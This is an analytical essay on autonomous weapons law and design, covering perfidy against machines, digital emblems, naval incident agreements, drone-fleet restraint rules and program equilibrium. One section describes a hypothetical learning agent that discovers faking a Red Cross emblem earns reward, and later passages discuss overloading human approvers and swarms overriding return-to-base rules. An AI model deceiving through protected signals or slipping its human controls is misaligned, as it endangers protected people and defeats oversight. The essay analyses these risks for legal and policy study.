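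Belief is the hardest element of perfidy to apply to a machine. Software calculates how likely the convoy is to be medical and then applies a rule, but it doesn't believe anything. On a strict reading, only a human belief counts, so deceiving a fully automatic weapon is not perfidy. The answer would then depend on a detail of the defender's procedure, because the same convoy would have deceived a person if an officer had glanced at the label "medical" and approved the decision to hold fire.

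White and colleagues propose a functional reading instead. If a system classifies a target as protected and therefore holds back an otherwise lawful attack, it has relied on the signal, whether or not it has a mind. The rule exists to keep protective signals reliable enough for armies to hold fire when they see them, and a false signal makes them less reliable in either case. They also treat the machine's decision as an extension of the decisions of the people it acts for.

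This argument is persuasive as an account of what states owe one another, but may be harder to defend in a criminal trial. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. The court's list of elements for this crime also refers to the confidence or belief of "persons". A prosecutor could reply that the defending commander trusted the signal when he set the weapons to obey it.

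Intent is easier in principle, because it belongs to the people who designed or sent the convoy, but it could be difficult to prove. A state may claim that its system learned the deception without anyone planning it, and investigators would need access to the system and its design history to test that claim.

### Deception that a program discovers

AI could also learn to misuse protected signs by itself. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), a post by Kwik and Wiese for the Lieber Institute at West Point, considers this possibility. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* summarises their example, in which an agent defending a military network discovers that posing as a Red Cross website stops attacks.

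Reinforcement learning could teach an agent to fake a protected signal. Suppose the agent earns a reward for every minute its server stays online. While trying different disguises, it presents the server as a Red Cross site. The attackers obey the law and call off the attack, so the agent learns to reuse that disguise, even without any information about what the Red Cross is.

This hypothetical example lacks two elements of perfidy under Article 37. Nobody intended to betray the attackers, and the disguise alone doesn't kill, injure or capture anyone. But if the operators find the disguise in their logs and leave the agent running, the deception becomes deliberate. If the server also controls weapons that then kill the attackers' soldiers, the case comes much closer to perfidy.

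White and colleagues discuss only deliberate deception and leave open what standard of foresight or recklessness should apply when software discovers a deception by accident. Under a strict intent requirement, a military would benefit from not checking what its software had learned. A recklessness standard would avoid this problem, and the risk is now easier to foresee because Kwik and Wiese have described it.

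### The compliance paradox

A weapon that reliably obeys protected signals gives the enemy more reason to fake them. White and colleagues call this the compliance paradox. Suppose an unmarked convoy has a 20% chance of getting past a weapon. If the weapon spares 60% of the convoys that show a medical signal, a fake signal raises the enemy's chance of getting through by 40 percentage points. If better engineering raises the share spared to 95%, the increase is 75 points. The improvement protects more real ambulances but nearly doubles the benefit of imitating one.

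A machine may be harder to deceive than a person in some ways, since it feels no pity for a soldier who appears wounded. But because it applies its rule consistently, an enemy can test it repeatedly to learn which signals stop it from firing. A trick that works once can work against every weapon with the same software. The enemy can also copy the trick across its own fleet, whereas human perfidy needs people willing to carry it out each time.

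White and colleagues use the paradox to support their reading of Article 37. If deceiving a machine were lawful, states would have a strong incentive to make their weapons less responsive to protective signals. A prohibition helps only to the extent that the enemy expects to be caught and punished. An enemy that thinks it can blame a learning algorithm still has much of its incentive to deceive.

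### What fifty fakes do to a signal

Suppose 100 convoys show the medical signal in a month, and 98 of them are genuine. If the enemy then adds 50 fakes, the genuine share falls from 98% to about 65%, even though the genuine convoys behave as before.

Suppose also that each genuine convoy carries 10 people, that each fake let through kills 20 defenders, and that firing on a convoy destroys it completely. The table gives the number of deaths under two simple policies.

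| | Spare every marked convoy | Fire on every marked convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 98 genuine, 2 fake | 40 | 980 |
| 98 genuine, 52 fake | 1,040 | 980 |

At first, firing on every convoy would kill more than 24 times as many people as sparing them all. After the enemy adds the fakes, firing kills slightly fewer. In general, firing leads to fewer deaths when the number of people a fake kills exceeds the number a genuine convoy carries times the ratio of genuine convoys to fakes. The added fakes lower that ratio from 49 to about 1.9. A commander who cares mostly about his own soldiers will feel pressure to fire much earlier.

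Automation could make the loss of trust in protected signals abrupt. Suppose engineers set a fleet to spare only convoys that are at least 90% likely to be genuine, and the software uses the share of marked convoys that are genuine as its estimate. The fleet will spare every marked convoy when that share is 98% and none when it is 65%. Human soldiers would probably lose trust more gradually and at different times.

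People in the genuine convoys would die as a result. Many of them might be the faking side's own wounded, which gives that side some reason to stop. But the commander who sends the carriers may not be responsible for the ambulances, and civilians and aid workers who depend on the same signals have no say in how an army misuses them.

The law does not allow the defender to choose a policy by comparing these totals. A medical vehicle can lose its protection if its own side uses it to harm the enemy, but other vehicles with the same sign keep theirs. The Geneva Conventions also forbid reprisals against the wounded and against medical staff and equipment, so the defender may not respond to fake ambulances by attacking real ones. He may stop and search a convoy, keep troops away from its route, or fire on carriers that launch drones.

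This rules out tit-for-tat as a way to protect the signal. Copying the enemy's last violation would itself be a war crime. Retaliation has to take another form, such as prosecution or attacks on lawful military targets, and these may come too late or be too weakly linked to the faked signals to deter more of them.

### What a cryptographic check can prove

A signal check would let the defender spare real convoys with less risk. Suppose the check rejects 90% of the fakes and 2% of the genuine convoys. Of the 150, about 96 genuine convoys and 5 fakes pass, so a convoy that passes is about 95% likely to be genuine. The two genuine convoys that fail are still protected, so failing the check is a reason to look more closely but not enough to justify an attack.

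The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a check of this sort for computer systems, known as the digital emblem. It relies on digital signatures. The owner of a secret key uses it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the owner's key produced the signature and that nobody has since changed the message. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, set out requirements for such emblems in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. In simplified form, a check could work like this:

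1. A state or another competent authority signs a statement that authorises a hospital to issue emblems.
2. The hospital signs an emblem that names one of its servers.
3. A military unit that is planning to attack the server looks for an emblem and checks both signatures.

If they are valid, the unit knows that someone with the hospital's key issued the emblem for that server, and that the authority approved the hospital. The unit must also be able to check without alerting the server's owner. Otherwise an army could put emblems on its systems and use each check as a warning of an attack. Fainchtein and colleagues argue that attackers will pay attention to emblems only if they are confident that a target can't fake one and that looking for one won't give them away.

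A valid signature doesn't show what the server is used for, or whether someone stole the key. Designers can limit the damage from theft with keys that expire quickly or that an authority can cancel. A dishonest authority is harder to deal with. The ICRC wants the system, like the physical emblem, to have no central controller, so each party to a war can authorise its own medical services. The state that sent the false convoy could therefore have signed the convoy's codes itself. A signature check would then reject none of the 52 fakes, and the genuine share would stay at 65%.

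The signature could still help afterwards. A defender that keeps a copy can show that someone used the state's key to vouch for the convoy. The state could claim that a thief had used the key, but it could less easily claim that a learning system had found a medical-looking pattern by accident.

A signature cannot force an attacker to hold fire. Hinck and colleagues cite attacks on protected facilities at Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and al-Atareb, Syria, in 2021, both of which took place after the parties had received the facilities' coordinates. In Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?*, the ICRC's Philippe Stoll describes a more modest aim, which is that attackers will no longer be able to say "I didn't know".

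### From servers to vehicles

The first version of the digital emblem would not have helped the defenders on the road. According to IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, it will identify its bearer by an internet domain name, and the current scope excludes short-range methods such as Bluetooth and QR codes. Fainchtein and colleagues mention that a later version might use a chip attached to the object. But a soldier could move a genuine chip from an ambulance to a drone carrier unless the designers bound each chip to its vehicle.

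Hinck and colleagues propose a more elaborate check for buildings. A hospital sends out a radar signal, which an approaching weapon uses with GPS to work out the hospital's position. The weapon looks up that position in a database of protected sites. It then sends a radio query to a tag at the hospital and breaks off the attack if it receives the right answer. Combining the signals makes them harder to fake, but jamming could block access to the database, and the radio query could warn people at the site that a weapon is coming. Such a warning would conflict with the secrecy that Fainchtein and colleagues consider essential.

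Hinck and colleagues suggest protecting people on the move by putting a radio tag on every hand-held weapon and sparing anyone without a tag. Every manufacturer would have to take part, and armies would have to add tags to all their existing weapons. A soldier could also make himself look protected by removing the tag from his weapon.

### The digital emblem in 2026

On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype, the Authentic Digital Emblem, developed with the university ETH Zurich. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reported that several national Red Cross societies had tested it and that the next phase of testing and refinement would take several years. The cost is still unknown. The ICRC's director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, said at the launch that no recognised digital emblem yet existed, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation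 d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026). It was also still undecided who may certify a humanitarian organisation. In November the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) still described the emblem as a project.

The technical standards are at an early stage too. The IETF listed a new draft of the requirements in July 2026, although its working group had planned to start the final review in November 2025. *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, a report by the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), is due in January 2028.

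States would also have to add the digital emblem to the law, as they have done with earlier signals. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, point out that the 1977 protocol added light and radio signals because a painted cross was no longer enough. These include a flashing blue light for medical aircraft at night, defined in Annex I of the protocol. States could amend that annex to include the digital emblem, or add it by negotiating a fourth protocol, which would take longer.

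## Agreements on how autonomous systems behave when they meet

Protected signals cover hospitals, the wounded and others outside the fighting, but not warships or armed drones that meet at sea. Restraint between these has to depend on other rules. Most proposals for such rules start from a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet planes flew close to one another, ships bumped, and both navies made threatening moves. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the talks took only two nine-day sessions because the negotiators were naval staffs who dealt with practical matters and avoided political attention.

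The agreement regulated conduct and left each navy free to build and arm whatever ships it liked. Its main rules were these:

- Ships had to avoid collisions and stay out of the other side's formations. A ship watching the other navy had to keep far enough away not to endanger or hamper it.
- Ships could not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at a passing ship, launch objects towards it or shine searchlights on its bridge.
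- Aircraft could not simulate attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop dangerous objects near them.

The signals in the agreement were mostly the flags, lights and sounds that sailors already used. Each side also had to broadcast a warning, normally three to five days ahead, of any exercise that could endanger ships or aircraft. Officers reported incidents through naval attachés, and the two navies met every year to review them.

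Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, concludes in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe but did not end them. This is a before-and-after comparison, and relations between the two countries were already improving in 1972, so it's hard to say how much of the change the agreement caused. Other navies evidently thought it useful. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed agreements of this kind.

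Shugart also mentions Soviet warships "shouldering" American ones in the 1980s, and cites a report of a collision in February 1988. That collision is a doubtful example of a breach, because the agreement covered only the high seas and the collision happened off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The two countries disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to sail there in that way, and no rule about safe distances could settle that disagreement.

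The same problem may explain why similar agreements that the United States and China signed in 1998 and 2014 have been less effective. Incidents have continued, many of them in waters whose ownership the two governments dispute.

### Aircraft and ships with nobody aboard

The 1972 agreement defines military aircraft as manned and warships as crewed. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and collided with it, and the drone crashed. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had been crewed. Some other rules require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as keeping a round-the-clock lookout, according to Breaking Defense.

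Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They drew on the 1972 agreement and on prize law, the rules European states developed for warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade). These ships spent long periods out of contact with their governments, as autonomous vessels may, so states agreed in advance on which ships they could attack and how to treat the crews.

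Horowitz renewed the proposal in 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and suggested it could build on existing US–China talks about maritime incidents. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the time is right because the technology is becoming useful to armies but its eventual form can still be influenced.

### What a rival could check

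A state can watch what an enemy drone does but can't read its code. Shugart therefore recommends rules about things the other side can verify. The table applies this test to the main kinds of rule discussed by Shugart and by Horowitz and Scharre.

| Rule | What a rival can observe | What it would need the software or its logs to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Whether a vessel shows the agreed light, flag or radio signal | Whether it is operating in the mode it signals |
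| Right of way | Its course and speed, and who gave way | How it will behave in situations it has not yet met |
| Keep-out distances and closed areas | The position of any vessel that sensors detect | What it will do to a craft that comes too close |
| Limits on return fire | Whether it fired, and often whether someone fired at it first | Whether it would hold fire in every case the rule covers |
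| Hotline | Whether anyone answers | Whether the explanation is true |

Marking an autonomous system is easy, but so is marking it falsely. A fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath lets the other pilot see the weapons directly, whereas a light that means "autonomous" can be switched on whether or not the system is autonomous. Shugart considers it hard to verify whether a machine is acting alone or under remote control. An honest mark can also mislead if the people who see it misunderstand the system. Horowitz and Scharre note that operators have sometimes misunderstood the automated systems they were running themselves, and a foreign captain would know much less about them.

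Right of way is the easiest rule to check because every routine encounter provides evidence. If a vessel broke the rule in 1% of encounters, a rival would have about a 5% chance of seeing 300 encounters in a row without a breach (0.99³⁰⁰), so a clean record of that length is good evidence that the breach rate is below 1%. But the count must restart after a software update, and a peacetime record doesn't show how the vessel would behave on its wartime settings.

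In principle, a rival can also see whether vessels respect a keep-out distance. The 1972 agreement set no distance in metres and left captains to judge what was safe. A program would need a number or some other exact rule, so negotiators would have to settle a question that the two navies had avoided. Closed areas may be hard to agree on, because both states often claim the places where an encounter is most dangerous. A government may refuse to keep its drones out of such a place for fear of weakening its claim. Small vessels are also hard to count, so a rival could miss some that break the rule.

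Agreements to keep weapons out of an area have had mixed results. India and China had agreed to restrict their forces along their disputed border, and when their soldiers clashed there in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs. Shugart thinks the agreements may have prevented more deaths, though they didn't prevent the clash. Disarming autonomous vessels in a contested area might prevent most of the harm they could do, apart from ramming, because they can't fight hand to hand as soldiers can.

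A hotline doesn't require either side to share its code, but it works only if someone answers. Shugart argues that China treats military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour. If so, China is least likely to answer when relations are worst, which is when both sides most need the hotline.

### A promise to shoot second

A limit on return fire is the rule closest to restraint between weapons. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could start without an agreement, by declaring that its autonomous vessels will fire back if attacked. If every state did this and also adopted a "shoot-second posture", in which its machines fire only if fired upon, no machine would fire first. This is tit-for-tat announced in advance, so a false report of incoming fire could start a flash war.

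The promise is also riskier for some forces than for others. Shugart observes that in missile combat at sea the side that attacks effectively first usually wins, and that a smaller navy can become the larger one within minutes by firing a surprise salvo. A state can easily accept a cheap patrol drone taking the first hit, but may not be willing to risk its main fleet.

The promise is difficult to verify from outside because a vessel that has not fired for months may simply not have been threatened. The most direct test would be for a rival to threaten the vessel and watch its response, but that would cause the kind of incident the rule is meant to prevent. Shugart warns that states may do this deliberately to learn how a machine is programmed.

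Shugart recommends starting with a declaration by the United States and its allies, then negotiating modest measures with China, and later a fuller set. The fuller set would include radio frequencies for communication between crewed and uncrewed craft, and a commitment not to blind the sensors that uncrewed craft use to avoid collisions. CNAS (2024) adds a way to signal that an operator has lost control of a vessel. Such a signal could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, though a state could also use it to excuse a deliberate attack.

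Shugart and Jacquelyn Schneider had a group of experts test these measures in a tabletop exercise set about six years in the future. The exercise suggested that the measures might not hold in a full-blown crisis, partly because leaders may want to use uncrewed craft for a low-stakes show of force. Shugart's fuller set of measures would let either side exempt its machines at any time from everything except a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. That makes the measures easier to accept but weak in a crisis. If a state announced an exemption, its rival would at least know that the machines might behave differently.

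### How a state can make restraint believable

A rival also has to believe that a state will still want to keep its promise later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme case, in which the United States develops AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other states. A rival that feared this might start a war first, even if the United States had no intention of threatening it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly commit not to use that power.

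Patell and Guest take their method from research on credible commitments in international relations. They sort the possible measures into two groups and support the argument with formal models:

- **Costly signals** are actions whose cost reveals a state's intentions or changes its incentives. A public promise is one example, because breaking it would damage the state's reputation.
- **Foreclosure guarantees** make the feared action very difficult or impossible.

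Costly signals face two problems here. The first, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem, is that a penalty that matters to a state today may look trivial once it has become far stronger. Suppose a state loses 10 points of reputation by breaking a promise. A state that would gain 5 points by breaking it will keep it, and one that would gain 100 will break it, but both can make the promise today. The second problem is that other countries normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, and a state with overwhelming power might leave them no way to do so.

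The second problem, called "type shift", is that intentions change. A rival may believe the current government and still worry about the next one, or about how gaining great power would change the current leaders.

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is hard to achieve if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain this power, and that it might take a combination of major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. Restraint becomes more feasible when the rival is uncertain, as it probably would be. Suppose a rival would go to war if it thought the chance of the United States gaining and misusing this power was above 10%. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain the power and thinks there is a 50% chance of misuse, the United States has to reduce that estimate to 10%. If the rival instead thinks there is a 50% chance that such power is possible, and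 a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if so, the overall danger is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Reducing the estimated chance of misuse from 50% to 40% is then enough.

The paper is about national power, but both problems also arise when autonomous weapons meet. A software update can change how a fleet behaves overnight, much as an election can change a government's intentions. A promise not to fire first is hard to believe if the first salvo could decide the war. The closest equivalent of a foreclosure guarantee would be to send unarmed vessels into a contested area. In some cases a rival could see that they carried no weapons, and wouldn't need to trust their software.

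### The treaty talks of November 2026

Diplomats have so far concentrated on what autonomous weapons may do to people, rather than on how the weapons behave when they meet. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group finished a three-year mandate in September 2026 with a report setting out elements of a possible instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states had agreed to the text.

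Public accounts of the report describe its definition and its treatment of humanitarian law, but mention no rules for encounters between opposing systems. On the group's last day, Turkey stated its understanding that a weapon may still perform autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, according to the United Nations transcript. On that reading, a patrol drone could return fire by itself. Turkey also said that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, which would rule out the inspections needed to check a limit on return fire.

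The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, so it could still become a binding protocol or something weaker. The main positions were these:

- **States seeking a treaty.** By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. It counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty at the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.
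- **The United States and Russia.** Both reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Anews. The convention works by consensus, so either could have blocked one.
- **The Red Cross.** The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest.

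Turkey, too, opposed using the experts' work as a step towards a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had wanted a faster process and called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Stop Killer Robots has also named the General Assembly as a possible forum, where no single state would have a veto.

Even the treaty that the Red Cross wants would still allow most fights between machines. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommended limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", which clearly include enemy combat drones. A ban on unpredictable weapons would help somewhat, since a rival can respond more safely to a machine whose behaviour it can anticipate. But rules for encounters would probably have to come from a separate agreement, or from the "other possible measures" that the experts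 can also consider under their new mandate.

### Which rules serve both sides

States may fear that any limit they accept will help an enemy that ignores it. Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma". According to the article, fewer than half of the countries at a February 2026 conference in Spain on the responsible use of military AI signed its pledge, although the pledge was non-binding and asked only for things such as human oversight and careful testing. The United States and China did not sign.

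The argument is strong when a rule takes away a military advantage. Horowitz and Scharre reply that states also share an interest in avoiding accidental war, and that some rules benefit even a selfish state. If two ships meet head-on and both turn to starboard, they pass safely. A captain who turns to port gains nothing and may cause a collision, so neither side has a reason to cheat or a need to inspect the other's software.

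Many encounters fall between these two cases. Each side wants to avoid a collision but would prefer the other to give way:

| | B gives way | B pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A pushes on** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

Let y be the chance that B gives way. A's expected payoff is 4y − 10(1 − y) if it pushes on and 3y + (1 − y) if it gives way. Pushing on is better only if y is above 11/12, or about 92%. Because the loss from a collision is so large, A gives way unless B is almost certain to do so.

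A collision does less harm when the ships have no crews. If each side loses 2 points in a collision instead of 10, pushing on is better once y exceeds 75%. This weakens the shared fear that supports the rules, just as states are replacing crewed ships with uncrewed ones. A machine that always gives way would make the problem worse, because its rival could push on without risk. The navies of 1972 had a partial remedy. They met every year, and each side could raise the other's bad behaviour there without having to respond to it at sea.

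Limits on return fire and closed areas are closer to a true prisoner's dilemma, since a state may gain a lot by breaking them once. Repeated encounters can still support such rules, but only if each side notices most of the other's breaches. This is a good reason to begin with conduct that radar and cameras can record. The difficulty of detecting breaches is also part of Shugart's case against trying to ban autonomous weapons, since an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software. Campaigners for a ban could fairly answer that rules for passing safely at sea do not protect civilians on land from being targeted by such weapons.

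Even measures that only prevent accidents can have military drawbacks. If states share methods for testing AI weapons, fewer will malfunction, but an enemy's weapons will also work better in a war. Horowitz and Scharre leave open which is more dangerous, a rival with unreliable weapons or one with effective weapons.

All these rules are easier to keep in peacetime, when neither side wants to sink the other's ships. Shugart expects the United States and China to abandon any limits they had placed on lethal autonomy if they fight a major war. Prize law governed ships in wartime for centuries, which shows that rules can work in war too. It broke down in the First World War because submarines had to surface to follow it, which exposed them to attack, and they could sink far more ships by ignoring it.

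## Design choices that make a weapon able to hold fire

A state can build restraint into its weapons without waiting for an agreement, but most rules that make a weapon hold fire also give an aggressive opponent something to exploit.

Suppose two states, North and South, both claim a strait, and each has 40 armed drones to patrol it. Each drone carries one missile, which hits half the time. South's fleet has orders to watch the strait and keep northern drones away from South's main harbour. South's designers want to avoid a shooting war, but they don't know whether North wants the same.

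### The price of a lost drone

The designers first have to decide how much a lost drone costs in the score that their control program tries to increase. A truce is worth nothing to a fleet that doesn't count its own losses, as the zero-sum dogfights showed. Let destroying an enemy drone be worth 1 point, and let losing one's own cost L points. (In the earlier notation, L is 1 + c.)

A high L makes a fleet easy to drive away with threats. Suppose staying on station is also worth 1 point, and a northern drone flies straight at a southern one. If p is the chance of a real attack, staying is worth 1 − pL on average and leaving is worth 0, so the southern drone should leave once p is above 1/L. That threshold is 50% when L = 2 but 5% when L = 20, so with the higher L, North could clear the strait by carrying out slightly more than one threat in twenty.

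### Waiting to be fired on

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines have an advantage over soldiers in holding fire. A soldier who isn't sure whether a stranger is about to shoot may fire first to save his own life. A robot doesn't need to put its own survival first, so its commander can have it wait, even at the risk of losing it. Arkin was mainly concerned with civilians, but the argument also applies to a drone facing another drone.

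Suppose a contact that means to attack will certainly destroy a drone that waits, while shooting a contact that meant no harm costs 8 points because it may start a war. If h is the chance that the contact means to attack, and only these two losses count, firing first is better when

hL > 8(1 − h), or h > 8/(8 + L).

The threshold is 80% for a drone whose loss counts as 2 points (L = 2) and 10% for a crewed aircraft whose loss counts as 72 points. The drone can therefore hold fire in many uncertain situations where the crew would shoot.

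One objection is that expendable machines also make attack cheap. If North's drones cost almost nothing, North loses little when South destroys them in retaliation. Military planners want such machines. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* described the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the US defence secretary announced in September 2026, as part of a shift from costly weapons to cheaper autonomous ones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange".

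Both points are sound, but they concern different decisions. Arkin's is about a single drone deciding whether to wait, and the reply is about a commander deciding whether to start a fight. South can have each drone ignore its own loss when it is unsure about a contact, while the program that runs the whole fleet counts every loss when it decides whether to attack or respond to an attack. This also makes the drones harder to coerce. It doesn't affect North, whose drones may be cheap enough that North doesn't mind losing them.

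A rule against firing first also gives up the opening salvo. If all 40 southern drones are within range of all 40 northern ones, a surprise salvo from North destroys 20 southern drones on average, and the 20 survivors destroy 10 in reply, leaving North with 30 drones and South with 20. But if South keeps only 10 drones in the air and the other 30 out of reach, the salvo can destroy at most 10. The reserve could then destroy about 15, leaving North with 25 and South with at least 30.

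South also has to define what counts as being fired on. If pointing a targeting radar at a drone counts, South may shoot at an opponent that was only aiming. If only a missile launch counts, North can surround every southern patrol before launching anything.

### How much to hit back, and when to let it go

Suppose South destroys an average of r drones for each one it loses. If North shoots down one drone and doesn't respond to South's retaliation, North gains 1 point and loses r × L, where L is now the value in points that North places on each of its own drones. North gains nothing overall from the attack as long as r is at least 1/L.

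A large r is dangerous after an accident. If both fleets answer each loss by inflicting r losses in return, one mistaken kill leads to r further losses, then r², and so on. The exchange dies out only if r is below 1, in which case the total is 1/(1 − r) losses, including the first. The reply must therefore be large enough to deter attacks while keeping r below 1.

The last column shows the case where North can hide half of its deliberate attacks, for instance behind jamming. South then has to hit back twice as hard for the attacks it traces.

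| L, North's cost of a lost drone | Smallest r that deters | Total losses after one accident | Smallest r if North hides half its attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

With L = 2 and half the attacks hidden, r has to be 1, so an exchange that begins with a visible accident no longer dies out. With L = 1.25, the exchange grows. Better sensors could therefore promote restraint more than a gentler reply rule would, because they let South reply less without inviting attack.

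South can't shoot down half a drone, so an r of 0.5 means answering each loss with a probability of one half. Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random in the same way, and the choice of which losses to forgive has to stay random. If South's program forgave the first loss of each week as a probable accident, North could shoot down 52 drones a year without retaliation and would choose the most useful ones. Forgiving any loss that North explains as a malfunction has the same weakness, since North could always supply an explanation.

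### Conduct that shows a drone is holding

If South wants to show that its drones will not fire first, keeping them at a distance that slows any surprise attack is more convincing than broadcasting a promise, because an attacker could broadcast the same promise. Suppose the missiles have a range of 10 km and South's drones stay 16 km from any northern drone. At 60 metres per second, a southern drone would need 100 seconds to come within range, and North could watch it on radar the whole time.

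A drone under this rule retreats when approached, so North could send its patrols a little further forward each day and take over the strait without firing a shot. To prevent this, South would need to set a line beyond which its drones would not retreat, and North would have to know where it was. A drone that flies a regular circuit to look harmless is also easier to ambush.

### When a person has to decide

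Requiring an officer to approve each shot gives South a chance to catch a mistake before anyone shoots, but North can overload her by sending many drones at once. If she needs 30 seconds to judge each drone and has 100 seconds of warning, she can judge only three. If ten approach together, the program's default determines whether the weapon fires on the other seven. Firing by default lets North provoke a war with a feint, while holding fire lets those seven drones approach unopposed.

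South could require human approval only for shots that start or enlarge a fight. The drones could then hold fire, or respond within the limit set by r, without it. North could still gain from a fast attack, but only until an officer authorised a larger response.

American doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that targeting principles approved in April 2026 envisage systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The principles also say that fast wars and enemy AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The shift to monitoring matters in the strait because a drone will fire if the officer monitoring it is too overloaded to stop the shot in time.

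### When the link fails

Most uncrewed systems still depend on a continuous link to an operator, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, and fall or drift off course without it. More capable patrol drones give South three options:

- **Go home.** No drone fires without supervision. North can clear the strait with a jammer.
- **Carry on under the last order.** Jamming no longer removes the patrol. But an order to attack stays in force after the reason for it has gone, and nobody can call the drone back.
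- **Stay for a limited time under a stricter rule.** The drone fires only if fired on, and leaves after, say, twenty minutes. North can jam it and then shoot it down, knowing that it may be unable to report who attacked.

The third seems best for South, provided the drones record what they see and the survivors bring the recordings home. The recordings let South trace a larger share of attacks, though they don't prevent them.

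In *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, Klare doubts that a return-to-base rule would hold, because a swarm whose members choose tactics together might override it. He is speculating and cites no swarm that has done so. Designers can reduce the risk by putting the rule in a separate controller that the planning software cannot change.

### Programs that read each other's code

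Each fleet has to judge the other without seeing its code. If the control programs could read each other's code before acting, the two sides could cooperate even in a single encounter. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his version of the game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program receives the text of both programs before choosing a move.

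The simplest cooperative program holds fire if the other program's text is identical to its own, and attacks otherwise. If both sides submit it, both hold and get 3 points each in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. If North submits anything else, South's program attacks, and North gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching to another program, so the pair is an equilibrium. This equilibrium doesn't depend on future encounters, because each program punishes a deviation in the same encounter.

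A rule that holds fire only when the two programs' texts are identical is extremely fragile. If North adds one blank line to its program, the texts differ and both sides attack, so North and South would have to install every update at the same moment. Each program could instead run the other to predict what it will do, but if both do this, neither will ever finish.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will hold fire against it. If FairBot finds a proof, it holds fire, and otherwise it attacks. It never holds fire against an attacker, because no valid proof exists that an attacker will hold fire.

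It is less obvious that two differently written FairBots would hold against each other, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The argument that they do goes like this:

1. Suppose there were a proof that both programs hold.
2. That proof would show each program that the other holds, so both would in fact hold.
3. The programs' logical system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself. It can therefore prove that *if* a proof of mutual holding exists, both hold.
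4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that whenever such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here S is "both programs hold".
5. So the proof exists. Both programs find it, and both hold.

Blank lines and variable names no longer matter, because only the program's behaviour has to be provable. In the original argument, the programs can search for a proof without limit. Andrew Critch later extended the argument to programs whose search is large but limited.

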